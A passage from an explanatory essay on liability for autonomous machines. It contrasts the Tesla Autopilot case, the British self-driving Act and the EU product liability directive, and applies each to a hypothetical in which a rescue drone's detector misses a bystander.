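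Dividing the compensation also weakens the maker's reason to improve the machine. Suppose a design change would have cost Tesla $60 million and prevented only this crash, which caused $129 million of harm. The change would have been worth making, but a company that expected to pay for a third of the harm would save only $43 million and have no financial reason to make it. Punitive damages can make up the difference, though juries award them unpredictably. The European directive uses a simpler method. A maker whose defective product contributed to an injury owes the victim full compensation, even if a third party such as a careless driver also contributed, and can then try to recover part of it from that third party.

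The British Act would not have protected McGee, because it does not count a system as self-driving if the driver has to watch the road. Electrek writes that he expected Autopilot to prevent such a crash because of how Tesla had marketed it. The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in terms that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

### Who compensates the bystander?

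Suppose the coordinator asked the right questions and set sensible limits, but the drone's detector failed to recognise a man in plain view. The table extends each legal approach to this mountain search, although the British Act covers only road vehicles.

| Approach | Who would probably pay | Who has most reason to prevent another injury |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility on the person in charge, as for pilots and masters | Her employer if she was careless; otherwise he needs a claim against the maker | The coordinator and the rescue service |
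| Protection for the user, as in the British Act | An insurer, which can then claim against the maker | The maker, which could also lose its authorisation |
| Duties across organisations, as in the EU | The maker, for the defect | The maker, the installer and the service, each for its own part |

Responsibility for the operation gives the coordinator a strong reason to be careful, but she cannot repair a detector. Imagine that 900 rescue services using these drones injure a total of ten people a year, at an average cost of 100,000 per injury. The maker could prevent half of the injuries by spending 300,000 a year on a better detector, which would save 500,000 in injury costs. If the services pay for the injuries, each pays about 1,100 a year on average. None would fund the better detector alone, and organising all 900 to fund it together would be difficult. If the maker pays for the injuries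 instead, funding the detector saves it a net 200,000 a year.

The maker, on the other hand, does not know that a school party is walking along the east ridge this afternoon. The coordinator may know, and she can easily forbid landings there. A law that protected her completely would remove one reason to forbid them. The British Act avoids this problem for car users by leaving them with the duties they can still perform, and a similar law for search teams could do the same. The coordinator would be responsible for the search area, the conditions on the day and her replies to requests when she had enough time to respond. The maker would be responsible for what its detector missed.

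The bystander would do best under the insurance arrangement, because he would be paid before anyone had settled whose fault the landing was. A rescue service could offer similar protection without waiting for Parliament, by buying insurance that pays injured bystanders without proof of fault. It could also insist on a purchase contract that requires the maker to reimburse the insurer for detector failures and to keep the drones' data for at least three years.
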